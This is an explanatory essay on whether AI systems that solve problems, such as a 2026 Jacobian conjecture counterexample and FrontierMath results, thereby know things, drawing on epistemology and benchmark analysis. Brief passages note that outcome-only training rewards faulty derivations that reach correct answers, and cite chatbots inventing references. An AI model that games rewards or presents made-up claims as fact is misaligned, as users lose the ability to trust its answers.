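# Problem-solving capability and knowledge in AI systems

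## What it means to solve a problem and what it means to know something

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to solve problems that specialists had tried and failed to solve for decades, most visibly in mathematics, but this does not settle whether anyone knows more as a result. Problem-solving capability is how often, and on how hard a task, a system produces output that meets the task's test of success. Knowledge requires at least a belief, or a state that plays the role of belief, that is true and not true by luck. Philosophers disagree about what else it requires. Capability and knowledge usually went together in the past because whoever solved a hard problem could normally explain the solution. One is more likely to occur without the other when a person cannot inspect all the steps that matter to the correctness of a process, which philosophers call epistemic opacity.

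An example comes from July 2026. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps built from polynomials that send each point of a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches or squashes the space around a given point. As Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, states the conjecture, a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere always has a polynomial inverse, a second map that undoes it. On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, presented a map in three variables that breaks this rule. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note his statement that he discovered it using Claude Fable 5, one of the company's models. The map sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

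- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, and three different inputs give the same output, as NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* explains. A reader can check the shared output with pencil and paper. The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), and no inverse could send that point back to all three. Checking the determinant takes longer, but it is routine algebra in which everything cancels except the −2.

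Someone who has done every line of this arithmetic can say that the conjecture is false and still not know why the terms cancel or how anyone would find such a formula. Tao's post appeared two days after the announcement, and the "digestion" in its title refers to the work of understanding these things once the check is done.

### How the systems work

Claude Fable 5 is a language model, a large artificial neural network made of simple computing units whose connections carry numerical weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the network processes an internet-scale body of text and code, often trillions of words, while an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network assigns a higher probability to the word or piece of a word that comes next. The resulting network continues text well but follows instructions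 poorly. Posttraining then adjusts it further, using examples of suitable responses and responses that people have ranked.

A reasoning model is a language model with additional training to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each problem many times and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make attempts like the rewarded ones more probable. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can assign the rewards by comparing each final answer with the known one or running the submitted code against a set of tests. In its plain form, the method rewards only the final result, so a sound derivation gets the same reward as a faulty one that happens to end in the right number.

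Millière and Buckner argue that the objective used to train a system does not fully describe what the system does. They call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that a system merely predicts words because it was trained to predict them. They are equally wary of reading too much into success. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance on a task from the competence the task is supposed to reveal. Good performance is evidence of competence, but later findings can overturn it. For example, researchers may discover that test questions leaked into the training text, or that some superficial pattern happened to go along with the right answers.

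### What a benchmark score records

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for marking, so that researchers can compare systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, runs a mathematical benchmark called FrontierMath. Its problems come from expert mathematicians and remain mostly unpublished, and its most difficult part is Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours and that the hardest take several days.

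When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best system scored about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). A prediction-market page from launch day, Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, gives 6.25% for OpenAI's o4-mini, which would be three of 48 problems. GPT-5 Pro later solved six, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's own announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 83.0% for the company's previous model and 87.8% for Claude Fable 5. On 12 September, 量子位 reported that Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved before, and that Epoch AI now regarded the tier as saturated, meaning too easy to tell the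 strongest systems apart.

The early and late scores come from different versions of the problem set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 the organisation found a fault in the grading of one problem and in the wording of another. In June, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, which left 43, two of them public. Faulty problems could explain only a small part of the low scores of 2025. Even if o4-mini had deserved a point on all 19 corrected or removed problems and had received none, its score should have been 22 out of 48, less than half.

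OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, because it paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems on the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. If leaked solutions had driven the scores, OpenAI's models should have done better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI held back. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% on the 28 and 55% on the 20. This is somewhat reassuring, but the numbers are small and the model is an older one. The Astra figure is also OpenAI's own measurement, taken at whichever effort setting scored highest.

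The score records only whether the final answer is correct. The model submits a short piece of Python code that returns the answer, often a whole number, and a program awards 1 point or 0. The instructions ask for an explanation, but Epoch AI gives no points for it. A score of 97.6% on the 41 private problems means 40 correct final answers.

One success on a problem does not mean that the system will succeed again. Reliability is the share of correct outputs that a process yields over a stated range of cases. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but only four of them were the same in both. Reliability also depends on which cases the range includes. A system can score almost perfectly on hard questions with known answers and still fail on nearly all important unsolved ones. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results on 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul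 Erdős and chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. The models had to deliver proofs or disproofs that a program could verify, on a budget of $300 per problem. A pre-release version of Astra solved two of the problems, or 3%, and the four other models solved none.

### What knowledge requires

On the textbook account of knowledge, a person S knows that P if and only if P is true, S believes that P, and S is justified in believing that P. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, found versions of this account in the work of Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer. He showed that the three conditions are not sufficient for knowledge. His argument assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that a person who is justified in one belief and deduces a second from it is also justified in the second.

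In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. From this strong evidence, Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith himself will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His conclusion is therefore true, he believes it, and he is justified in believing it because he deduced it from other justified beliefs. Yet he plainly does not know it, because his belief is true on account of the coins in his own pocket, while his evidence was about the coins in Jones's.

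Reliabilists, of whom Alvin Goldman is the best known, look instead at the process that produced a belief. For the belief to count as knowledge, that process must produce true beliefs in a high share of cases, whether or not the believer can cite reasons. On this view, Smith does not know, because he reached the truth from a false premise by coincidence, and reasoning that way would mislead him in almost any similar situation.

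A model can end up in a position much like Smith's on a benchmark, where it gets the point even if it reached the right integer through two errors that cancelled out. Luck can't plausibly explain a score of 40 out of 41 when the answers are hard to guess. But any particular one of the forty correct answers could still be due to luck, and a user usually wants to rely on a particular answer.

In 1949, Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle or play chess. People can do these things well without being able to state the principles they follow. Ryle held that such a skill is more than knowing a set of propositions. He argued that if applying a proposition intelligently always required knowing another proposition about how to apply it, nobody could ever start. Other philosophers have replied that knowing how is a kind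 of knowing that. Test scores are more direct evidence of something like knowing how than of knowing that. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five definitions of knowledge to language models. All five concern knowing that, and whether a model satisfies any of them depends heavily on what one counts as a belief.

Understanding is different again, because it means grasping why something is so. A person shows understanding by explaining the matter, applying the explanation to new cases and saying when it would fail. A patient who hears from a competent doctor that two medicines must not be combined knows this, but cannot say whether a third would be safe. A reader who has worked through Alpöge's formula did not need to take anyone's word for it, but is hardly better able than the patient to handle new cases. The arithmetic for three variables does not indicate whether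 the conjecture holds for maps in two, where it remains open, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*.

### Who knows, and who can check

"We now know that the conjecture is false" is a sentence about the research community, not about Claude Fable 5 or about Alpöge as its user. It is hard to say whether the system knows this, because it is unclear whether anything in its weights or written steps amounts to a belief. Alpöge could know that the conjecture was false once he had checked the formula, even if he could see little of how the model arrived at it. A user who couldn't check the formula would have had to rely on the system's past record or on someone more expert.

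A research community knows something when its members have tested the result, can find it again and can build on it, even if no single member understands every part. This can happen long after the result is verified. Astra settled five of Bloom's 68 problems in the benchmark run and in further attempts with larger budgets, and a program has verified all five solutions. Epoch AI wrote that mathematicians would have to digest the solutions before anyone could say what kind of mathematics they contain.

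How far each of these parties can get depends on the checks that a task allows. A program can easily check an answer to a FrontierMath problem, but only because a mathematician worked out the answer beforehand. Alpöge's formula can be checked without an answer key. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a collection of unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program could also recognise without one. Proof assistants such as Lean can check every step of a whole proof if it is written in a formal language, but the formal version can be far longer. An OpenAI model's resolution of one Erdős problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A person must also judge whether the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant.

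For other tasks, the only check is slow reading by experts. The Jacobian conjecture shows how much the work of checking depends on the form of the answer, since a counterexample needed only algebra to check but a proof in prose needed expert scrutiny. Several mathematicians, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, claimed to have proved the conjecture, and according to SciTechDaily, other mathematicians found subtle errors in each attempt. To grade proofs by AI systems in October 2026, the First Proof (2026) project brought thirty expert reviewers together for two days. They read at most fifty solutions, from five systems working on ten research problems, so grading took more than one reviewer-day per solution. The systems had taken no more than 24 hours each. The best system answered nine problems correctly, and GPT-6 Astra, queried directly, answered seven.

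Expert time is scarce, and AI output is growing. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, relays a warning from Alexander Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, that there are already too few mathematicians to process the results people produce with AI. An answer that an expert could check in principle is of little use to someone who must make a decision before any expert has read it.

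Finally, some tasks cannot be checked yet. Nobody can mark a ten-year forecast of a new law's effect on employment until the ten years have passed, and researchers may disagree for even longer about whether a proposed theory was worth pursuing. Neither reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers nor automatically marked benchmarks can include such tasks. The steepest measured gains, like those on Tier 4, therefore come from the tasks that are easiest to check. Assuming that a system is equally reliable on questions nobody can mark is an extrapolation that scores on checkable questions cannot confirm.

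## Whether a system that solves problems knows the answers

Three people score ten out of ten on a test that asks whether each of ten numbers is prime. Ann has memorised the answer key her teacher gave her. Ben has a strong feeling about each number, which he mistakes for insight, and all ten feelings happen to be right. Someone guessing at ten yes-or-no questions has one chance in 1,024 of a perfect score. Carla divides each number by every prime up to its square root, which takes fourteen divisions for 2,027, and answers "prime" if none of them divides it exactly. Her method works because a number that has divisors besides 1 and itself must have a prime divisor no larger than its square root.

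Ann, Ben and Carla get the same score. Theories of knowledge distinguish between them, although the theories differ on how to treat Ann. Starting with people lets us postpone the question of whether a machine believes anything, because all three clearly believe that 2,027 is prime.

### Five accounts of knowledge

In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. For processes that start from other beliefs, such as memory and inference, he required only that they yield mostly true beliefs when the starting beliefs are true. Carla's arithmetic is reliable in this way, but Ben's feelings are unreliable because they would be right only about half the time over many such tests. Ann's memory is reliable, so she knows the answers as long as her teacher's key came from a reliable source too.

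A difficulty for Goldman is that one can describe the same process narrowly or broadly. If Ann's process is "recalling this key", it is right every time. If it is "answering questions about primes", it fails on 2,029, which is not on the key. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Benchmark designers face a version of it whenever they choose the range of cases over which a score should measure reliability.

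Ernest Sosa, in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), compared a belief to an archer's shot. A skillful shot can hit the target without hitting because of the skill, as when one gust of wind blows it off course and another blows it back. Sosa calls a shot apt if it hits because of the archer's skill. A belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence, which Sosa calls animal knowledge. Reflective knowledge also requires the believer to competently grasp that the belief is apt. Gettier's Smith is like the archer whose shot the second gust saved, because he reasoned well but reached the truth by accident.

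Carla's beliefs are apt, and Ben's are not. Ann's case is harder because her teacher did the finding out. Jennifer Lackey used cases like this to argue against Sosa that people learn a great deal from others and deserve little credit for it. Sosa answered that the competence behind such a belief can belong partly to the believer and partly to other people. On that view, Ann knows, though most of the credit goes to her teacher.

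Safety theorists, such as Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard, hold that a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. This condition has to be adapted for mathematics, because 2,027 could not have failed to be prime, so even Ben's belief that it is prime could not have been false. Safety theorists therefore usually ask whether the same way of forming beliefs could easily have led to a false one. Ben's could, because he could easily have had the opposite feeling. Ann's belief is safe unless her teacher happened to pick the one correct key from a pile of faulty ones. Sosa denies that knowledge has to be safe in this sense, just as an archer's shot can be apt even if a gust could easily have spoiled it, as long as no gust came.

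Other philosophers hold that a believer needs reasons she can find by reflection. Laurence BonJour argued for this in 1980 with the case of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant with no evidence that he is one. Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and he is right. BonJour held that the belief is unjustified because, from Norman's own point of view, it is no better than a hunch. Carla can cite her divisions and Ann her teacher, but Ben can cite only his feelings. Reliabilists reply that small children and animals know many things they can give no reasons for.

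Karl Popper rejected the focus on believers. In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, a 1967 lecture, he argued that scientific knowledge consists of theories, problems and arguments, which exist in books and journals whether or not anyone believes them. One of his examples was a set of logarithm tables that a computer calculates and prints. The tables might stay in libraries for years without anyone looking at many of the figures, but Popper held that each figure contains objective knowledge. He required only that someone could in principle understand it. He also counted theories that may turn out to be false, so his sense of "knowledge" is broader than the one that requires truth.

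| Account | Ann, who memorised the key | Ben, whose feelings were lucky | Carla, who divides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman: a reliable process produced the belief | Knows, if the key has a reliable source | Does not know | Knows |
| Sosa: the belief is true because of competence | Knows, with most of the credit going to her teacher | Does not know | Knows, and knows reflectively if she grasps that her method is sound |
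| Safety: the method could not easily have led to a false belief | Knows, unless she could easily have had a faulty key | Does not know | Knows, unless she is prone to slips |
| Access: the believer can find good reasons | Knows, if she can recall why the key deserves trust | Does not know | Knows |
| Popper: the solution itself is knowledge | Her answers are objective knowledge | His answers are too | Her answers are too, and her written divisions give others an argument to test |

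All of these accounts allow that Ann may know that 2,027 is prime, even though she cannot work out whether 2,029 is. Likewise, evidence that a system memorised answers shows that the test overstated its ability to solve new problems, but does not by itself show that the system lacks knowledge of those answers.

### The swamping problem

Ben's answers are as correct as Carla's, so it is not obvious what she has that is worth more. Linda Zagzebski argued that a true belief seems no better for having come from a reliable process, just as a good espresso tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine. The value of truth "swamps" the value of reliability. Plato raised the underlying question in the *Meno*, where a traveller with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa arrives just as surely as one who knows the way.

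Sosa replies by returning to the archer. People value a performance for more than its result, and a hit through skill is a better performance than a lucky hit. Similarly, a belief that is true through competence is the believer's own achievement in a way that a lucky true belief is not. This explains why Carla deserves more admiration than Ben, but it gives someone who only wants to find out whether 2,027 is prime less reason to care whether a correct answer came from competence or luck.

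In 2009, Goldman and Erik Olsson gave a reply that is more useful to such a person. Someone who reached a true belief by a reliable process is likely to reach more true beliefs later, because the process will usually still be available, so Carla will probably get the next test right as well.

The swamping problem also depends on the assumption that the belief is true. This is reasonable for an answer like the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, because anyone can do the algebra, and the model's record no longer matters once they have. When readers cannot check an answer, the reliability of the process that produced it may be their main reason to think it is true. Reliability is then valuable as evidence, and Zagzebski's argument does not count against that value.

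### Five definitions for language models

Goldman, Sosa and BonJour wrote about human believers. To apply such accounts to a language model, one first has to say what would count as a belief. Fierro and colleagues propose that a model believes a statement if it assigns it high confidence compared with the alternatives. They also define a stronger kind of belief, under which the model must believe everything that follows from the statement and nothing that contradicts it. They then offer these five definitions:

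- On the true-belief definition, which they take from Crispin Sartwell, a model knows a statement if it is true and the model believes it in the stronger sense.
- The justified-belief definition requires a true statement, ordinary belief and some justification, such as a rationale that the model gives or a source in its training text.
- A third definition treats knowledge as basic, following Williamson, and says that a model knows whatever its "knowledge bank" contains.
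- On the virtue definition, which comes from Zagzebski, the statement must be true and the model must believe it only because it aims at the truth.
- The predictive definition, after J. L. Austin, is a looser version of the true-belief one. The model must probably know the statement and also its relevant consequences.

Some of these translations are rough. Williamson holds that nobody can know a falsehood, but the third definition allows falsehoods in the knowledge bank. The stronger kind of belief is also impossible for humans, because anyone who accepts the basic axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them, including those no mathematician has found.

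Fierro and colleagues tested some of the definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, by asking it about the platypus. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers imply that a platypus is not a mammal, so the model fails the true-belief definition. It passes the predictive one, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right nearly all the time. It also passes the justified-belief definition, because when asked for an explanation it gave a correct step-by-step one, including the fact that a few mammals lay eggs. The example shows how much the verdict depends on the definition, but the contradiction is weak evidence of ignorance, because many zoologists would say in conversation that mammals do not lay eggs, meaning that they normally don't.

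The same researchers surveyed 105 people, including about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists. The virtue definition was the most popular among philosophers, with 62% accepting it, compared with 47% for the justified-belief definition. Among computer scientists, 57% accepted each. The two groups disagreed about the true-belief definition, which 52% of computer scientists accepted and 49% of philosophers rejected. Sixty percent of philosophers rejected the predictive definition, though Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in their question misled some people. The knowledge-bank definition drew the most opposition, with 84% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists rejecting it.

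When asked whether language models know things now, 54% of philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31% saying no and 34% saying yes. More respondents in both groups said such models could know things in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). Only 22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists ruled out knowledge in non-humans generally.

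These figures come from unpaid volunteers, recruited mostly through mailing lists, and date from 2024, well before the mathematical results of 2026, so they can't establish what either profession thinks today. Awkwardly, the respondents preferred the definition that is hardest to apply. Fierro and colleagues themselves call it an open question how anyone could test whether a model reached a belief by aiming at the truth.

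### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

*From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge instead of giving a single yes-or-no verdict. It grants language models instrumental knowledge, which is knowledge of true propositions that a system has in virtue of its abilities. The system must be able to give suitable answers across a wide range of tasks, so a memorised key like Ann's would not be enough. Yildirim and Paul suggest that a model does this by inferring the kind of task from the text. For instance, "TL;DR" signals that a summary should come next.

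Worldly knowledge requires a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of real things and how they cause one another to behave. People know that a ball is easier to balance on a box than a box on a ball because they can work out how each object would move. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, answered this question correctly ten times out of ten. But when Yildirim and Paul changed "ball" and "box" to "sphere" and "cube", it answered incorrectly eight times out of ten. They suggest that it may have compared how plausible the phrases sounded instead of working out what the objects would do. GPT-4 is far out of date, so its failure is weak evidence about current systems, but changing the words while keeping the physics the same is still a good way to distinguish the two kinds of knowledge.

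On this view, a model can have more or less worldly knowledge. A model too small to store all its training text has to compress it, and one way to compress descriptions of the world is to represent the things they describe. These representations take up capacity, so Yildirim and Paul expect training to produce only as much world structure as is useful for common tasks. A rough grasp of physics is enough to predict whether a liquid will flow left or right, but not its exact path. A model might therefore do well on ordinary questions and poorly on ones that need finer detail.

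Goddu, Noë and Thompson rejected the whole proposal in *LLMs don't know anything* (2024). They argue that a language model is a tool, like a map or an abacus, and that only the people who make or use a tool have knowledge. They also argue that prediction never amounts to understanding causes. Someone who sees the light on a wall turn green, yellow and red over and over can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces it or what would change the sequence. In their view, people acquire the idea of a cause through their own and others' goal-directed actions, and "instrumental knowledge" properly means knowledge of what one's actions bring about.

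The comparison with maps is less convincing now that AI systems produce answers that neither their makers nor their users had. GPT-6 Astra's solutions to open Erdős problems, for example, did not come from a mathematician who already knew them. But producing new answers isn't enough to show that a system knows them, because a telescope also reveals things nobody knew before, and nobody thinks the telescope knows them. A defender of machine knowledge has to point to something a telescope lacks, such as the ability to work out an answer to a new question.

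The traffic-light argument applies best to a system that only observes. Pretraining fits that description fairly well, but reinforcement learning fits it less well because the model changes in response to the results of its own attempts. A model that writes code, runs it and corrects the errors also affects something and responds to the outcome. Goddu and colleagues could reply that the goals still belong to the engineers. That would defend their claim that the model is not an agent, but it would not show that the model can never learn what its outputs cause.

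### Missing belief, grounding and answerability

The most direct case against machine knowledge is that language models have no beliefs. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe text generation as a random walk in which the system picks each next word according to the model's probabilities. The same procedure produces true and false continuations, and they argue that nothing in it is directed at truth. They argue that a larger model estimates more accurately what text is likely, but has no better access to what is true.

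That description is accurate, but it leaves out how the model arrives at the probabilities. One program might look up "2,027" in a stored list, while another carries out Carla's fourteen divisions, and both might then give "prime" a probability of 99%. Both are taking a step in a random walk, but only the second can deal with 2,029. Inferring from the form of the output that nothing inside the model tracks the truth is close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones.

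Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, gives a different reason for doubting that chatbots have beliefs. He holds that believing something means committing oneself to its truth despite uncertainty, and that neither the commitment nor the hesitation is easy to find in a language model. A functionalist would answer that a state is a belief if it functions as one, for example by guiding answers to many questions and changing when new evidence comes in. Daniel Dennett went further, as Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. He held that it can be worth treating a chess program as if it "believes" that a bishop is threatened, simply because this helps to predict its next move. Freire and colleagues add that the usefulness of talking this way is no evidence about what the program is really like.

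A second objection concerns grounding, the connection between words and the things they are about. Freire and colleagues retell a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which a very intelligent octopus listens in on messages between two stranded people. It learns to predict the messages so well that it can impersonate one of the people. The deception fails when a good reply depends on circumstances the octopus cannot observe. Bender and Koller conclude that exposure to the form of language does not by itself give access to meaning.

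Some philosophers and cognitive scientists reply that a word's meaning lies largely in its connections to other words and the inferences it supports. Classifying something as a dog, for instance, means being able to infer that it is an animal. Freire and colleagues doubt that this theory fits how language models process text, though they also cite experiments in which models developed internal representations of the world from text alone.

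The grounding objection is weakest in mathematics. Nobody perceives that 2,027 is prime, and a system that handles division, factors and proofs correctly seems to grasp most of what the word "prime" means. The objection has more force for physical things, but a person who has never visited Turin can still know that it is in Italy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* distinguishes knowledge of facts like this one from knowledge by acquaintance, such as knowing one's mother. A defender of grounding would point out that someone who has never visited Turin has still visited other places, unlike a model trained only on text.

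A model cannot answer for what it asserts, but this does not show that it lacks knowledge. Carla would know that 2,027 is prime even if she never told anyone and nobody could hold her to account. The lack of accountability is a serious difficulty for a separate question, which is whether users can gain knowledge by taking a chatbot's word. A person who tells others a fact gives her word for it. They can demand her reasons, and if she was careless, she can apologise or lose their trust. A chatbot can print an apology, but it has no standing to lose.

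Broersen's main argument is that chatbots do not base their own conversation on the knowledge they display. A chatbot might explain correctly why inventing a reference is misleading and then invent one in its next answer. Broersen argues that this explains hallucinations, meaning false statements presented as fact, and that more data and training of the same kind will not help. People also fail to act on what they know, but Broersen considers the failure in chatbots more fundamental.

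An inconsistency between words and conduct is good evidence that something is missing, since a belief normally guides both what a person says and what she does. It's much harder to show that no further training could remove the inconsistency. Reinforcement learning rewards what a model does, so researchers can measure whether it reduces the inconsistency. Broersen recommends still speaking of what chatbots know, but in the sense that applies to a text, which can contain knowledge without believing anything. This comes close to Popper's view of the logarithm tables.

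### What turns on the choice of theory

David Chalmers suggests testing whether a dispute is only about words by banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement is left. Without the word "knowledge", Yildirim and Paul could agree with Goddu and colleagues that language models give many useful, true answers, and the quarrel over whether to call this ability instrumental knowledge would disappear. They would still disagree about whether a system can learn about causes by training on text, which experiments can help to decide. Popper also set the verbal question aside, remarking that it was of no interest whether he was entitled to call the unread logarithms knowledge.

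The evidence one would collect about a system depends on one's theory of knowledge. A follower of Goldman would measure how often the system is right over a range of questions like those it will face in use. Someone who thinks knowledge requires safety would reword the questions and run them again, to see how easily a correct answer turns into a wrong one. On Sosa's account, one would need to find out why the system succeeded, which may mean examining its internal workings. If knowledge requires access to reasons, one has to check that the reasons the system gives are good and that they helped produce the answer. On Popper's approach, one can ignore the system and criticise the solution, provided someone is able to do so.

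These tests can give different results for the same system. A model that had memorised every answer on a test would get a perfect score every time it took that test, and might do well on reworded versions, but could still fail on new problems. Most of the theories would accept that it knows the answers it memorised, just as Ann knows hers. Someone who wants to ask it a new question also needs to find out whether it has a method like Carla's.

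## Whether a person can know something by relying on a system they cannot check

Most of what people know comes from sources they have not checked. A nurse who reads 39.2 °C off a thermometer knows that her patient has a fever, even if she cannot explain how the sensor works. A traveller who hears from a railway employee that the last train leaves at 23:10 knows when it leaves. Hardly anyone would deny that both have knowledge, so being unable to check a source does not by itself rule out knowledge. The important questions are why the nurse and the traveller can reasonably rely on their sources, and whether the user of an AI system can be in the same position.

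### Instruments and testifiers

A nurse uses a thermometer as an instrument. Its display depends on the patient's temperature, and the manufacturer has compared its readings with a standard over a stated range. She can reasonably rely on it only if she has some reason to think that it works and that she is using it within that range. A mercury thermometer, for example, is useless below −39 °C, where mercury freezes, no matter how well it has performed in hospitals.

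The traveller relies on testimony. She assumes the employee understood her question, is in a position to know the answer and is giving it honestly. David Hume thought such trust must rest on experience of how often people's reports turn out to be true. Thomas Reid held that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason to doubt it.

Chatbots look like testifiers because they answer questions in sentences. In *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Thalmann (2026) calls their fluent answers a form of "quasi-testimony", which can influence belief as a person's word does, although no human knower backs it. Reid's default trust is hard to extend to chatbots. Trusting strangers by default is plausible because they have much the same senses and interests as the listener and usually lose something if caught lying. A company could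 vouch for its chatbot's answers, as a publisher does for an encyclopaedia, but AI companies usually warn users to check important answers instead. A user therefore needs evidence of how often the system is right, as she would for an instrument.

Thalmann concludes that a neural network is best understood as an instrument. Its outputs can carry knowledge when people train, test and correct it properly, and the competence belongs mainly to those people and their practices. An advantage of this view is that it leaves open whether the system believes anything. But unlike a thermometer, which measures one quantity, a chatbot accepts almost any question, so nobody can calibrate it over its whole range. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI*, add that small changes in phrasing can lead to entirely different conclusions. The company may also replace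 the model, and the old version's record is then only indirect evidence about the new one.

### Epistemic opacity

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, argues that computers have pushed people away from the centre of the search for knowledge. He writes that "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities" now exist in a growing number of scientific fields, and that people have to work out how to evaluate methods that exceed their abilities. He defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible to know them all.

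*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) restates this definition in terms of justification. A person may be unable to access the steps that justify a result, for example because a computer discards them faster than she can follow. Or she may have access to every step, but there may be too many for her to survey. Someone who knows how a processor's circuits work could justify every step of a program that only displays "hello world". The 1.2 million lines of the Lean proof of an Erdős problem are accessible to anyone with the file, but reading them at ten seconds a line would take more than 3,300 hours. Philosophers had already debated surveyability when discussing the computer proof of the four-colour theorem.

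Humphreys originally attributed opacity to speed, since a person could in principle examine each step of a computation if it ran slowly enough. *Extending Ourselves*, a review of his 2004 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, mentions another source, the lack of an explicit algorithm linking inputs to outputs. This second source is closer to the difficulty with language models. Someone could slow a model down, confirm that every multiplication was correct, and still not know why they led to a true answer instead of a false one.

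Opacity does no harm when people can check the result in another way, as they could with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. When they cannot, they have to decide how far to defer to the system. Linda Zagzebski holds that a person should let an authority's judgement replace her own reasons instead of weighing the two together. An example supports her view. Suppose a system answers 95% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, a user answers 70% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 1,000 questions, they will disagree on about 320, and the system will be right on 285 of those, so a user who always kept her own answer when they disagreed would be right on only 35 of them, or 11%.

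This argument works only if the 95% applies to the questions at hand. Jennifer Lackey also objects that someone who sets her own reasons aside completely cannot notice when an authority says something outrageous. A sensible user would defer on most disagreements but keep enough of her own judgement to catch absurdities, though it would take experiments to find out how well people do this.

### Computational reliabilism

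Durán and Formanek's answer to opacity is computational reliabilism, which applies Goldman's theory of justified belief to computer simulations. A researcher's belief about the results of a simulation is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. Nobody has to inspect the individual steps. Goldman did not require believers to know that their methods are reliable, but Durán and Formanek ask more of scientists, who must be able to give reasons for trusting the procedures by which they judged the simulation reliable. They name four sources of reliability:

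- Verification establishes that the program solves its mathematical model correctly, and validation compares the results with observations of the world.
- Robustness analysis asks whether models with different structures give the same result, which makes it less likely that the result comes from a peculiarity of one model.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations shows which techniques have worked before and which have failed.
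- Expert knowledge helps researchers choose the assumptions and recognise implausible results. By itself it is a rather weak source, because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness analysis by comparing two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represents individual people and their contacts, and the other divides the population into regions linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the regional model predicted that a larger part of the population would be infected, by 5 to 10%. Durán and Formanek take the agreement as a good reason to trust the predicted timing. It is some reason to trust it, but both simulations started from identical initial conditions, so if those were wrong, both could predict the same wrong timing.

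Durán and Formanek also admit that they cannot say where the chain of reliable procedures ends. A simulation may depend on a random number generator, for example, which itself needs a reliable test. The chain could naturally end with a direct comparison with the world, such as a count of actual infections. Where data are scarce, as in climate science, they accept that researchers have to rely more on expert judgement. That is sometimes unavoidable, but it means relying most heavily on the source they rank as weak.

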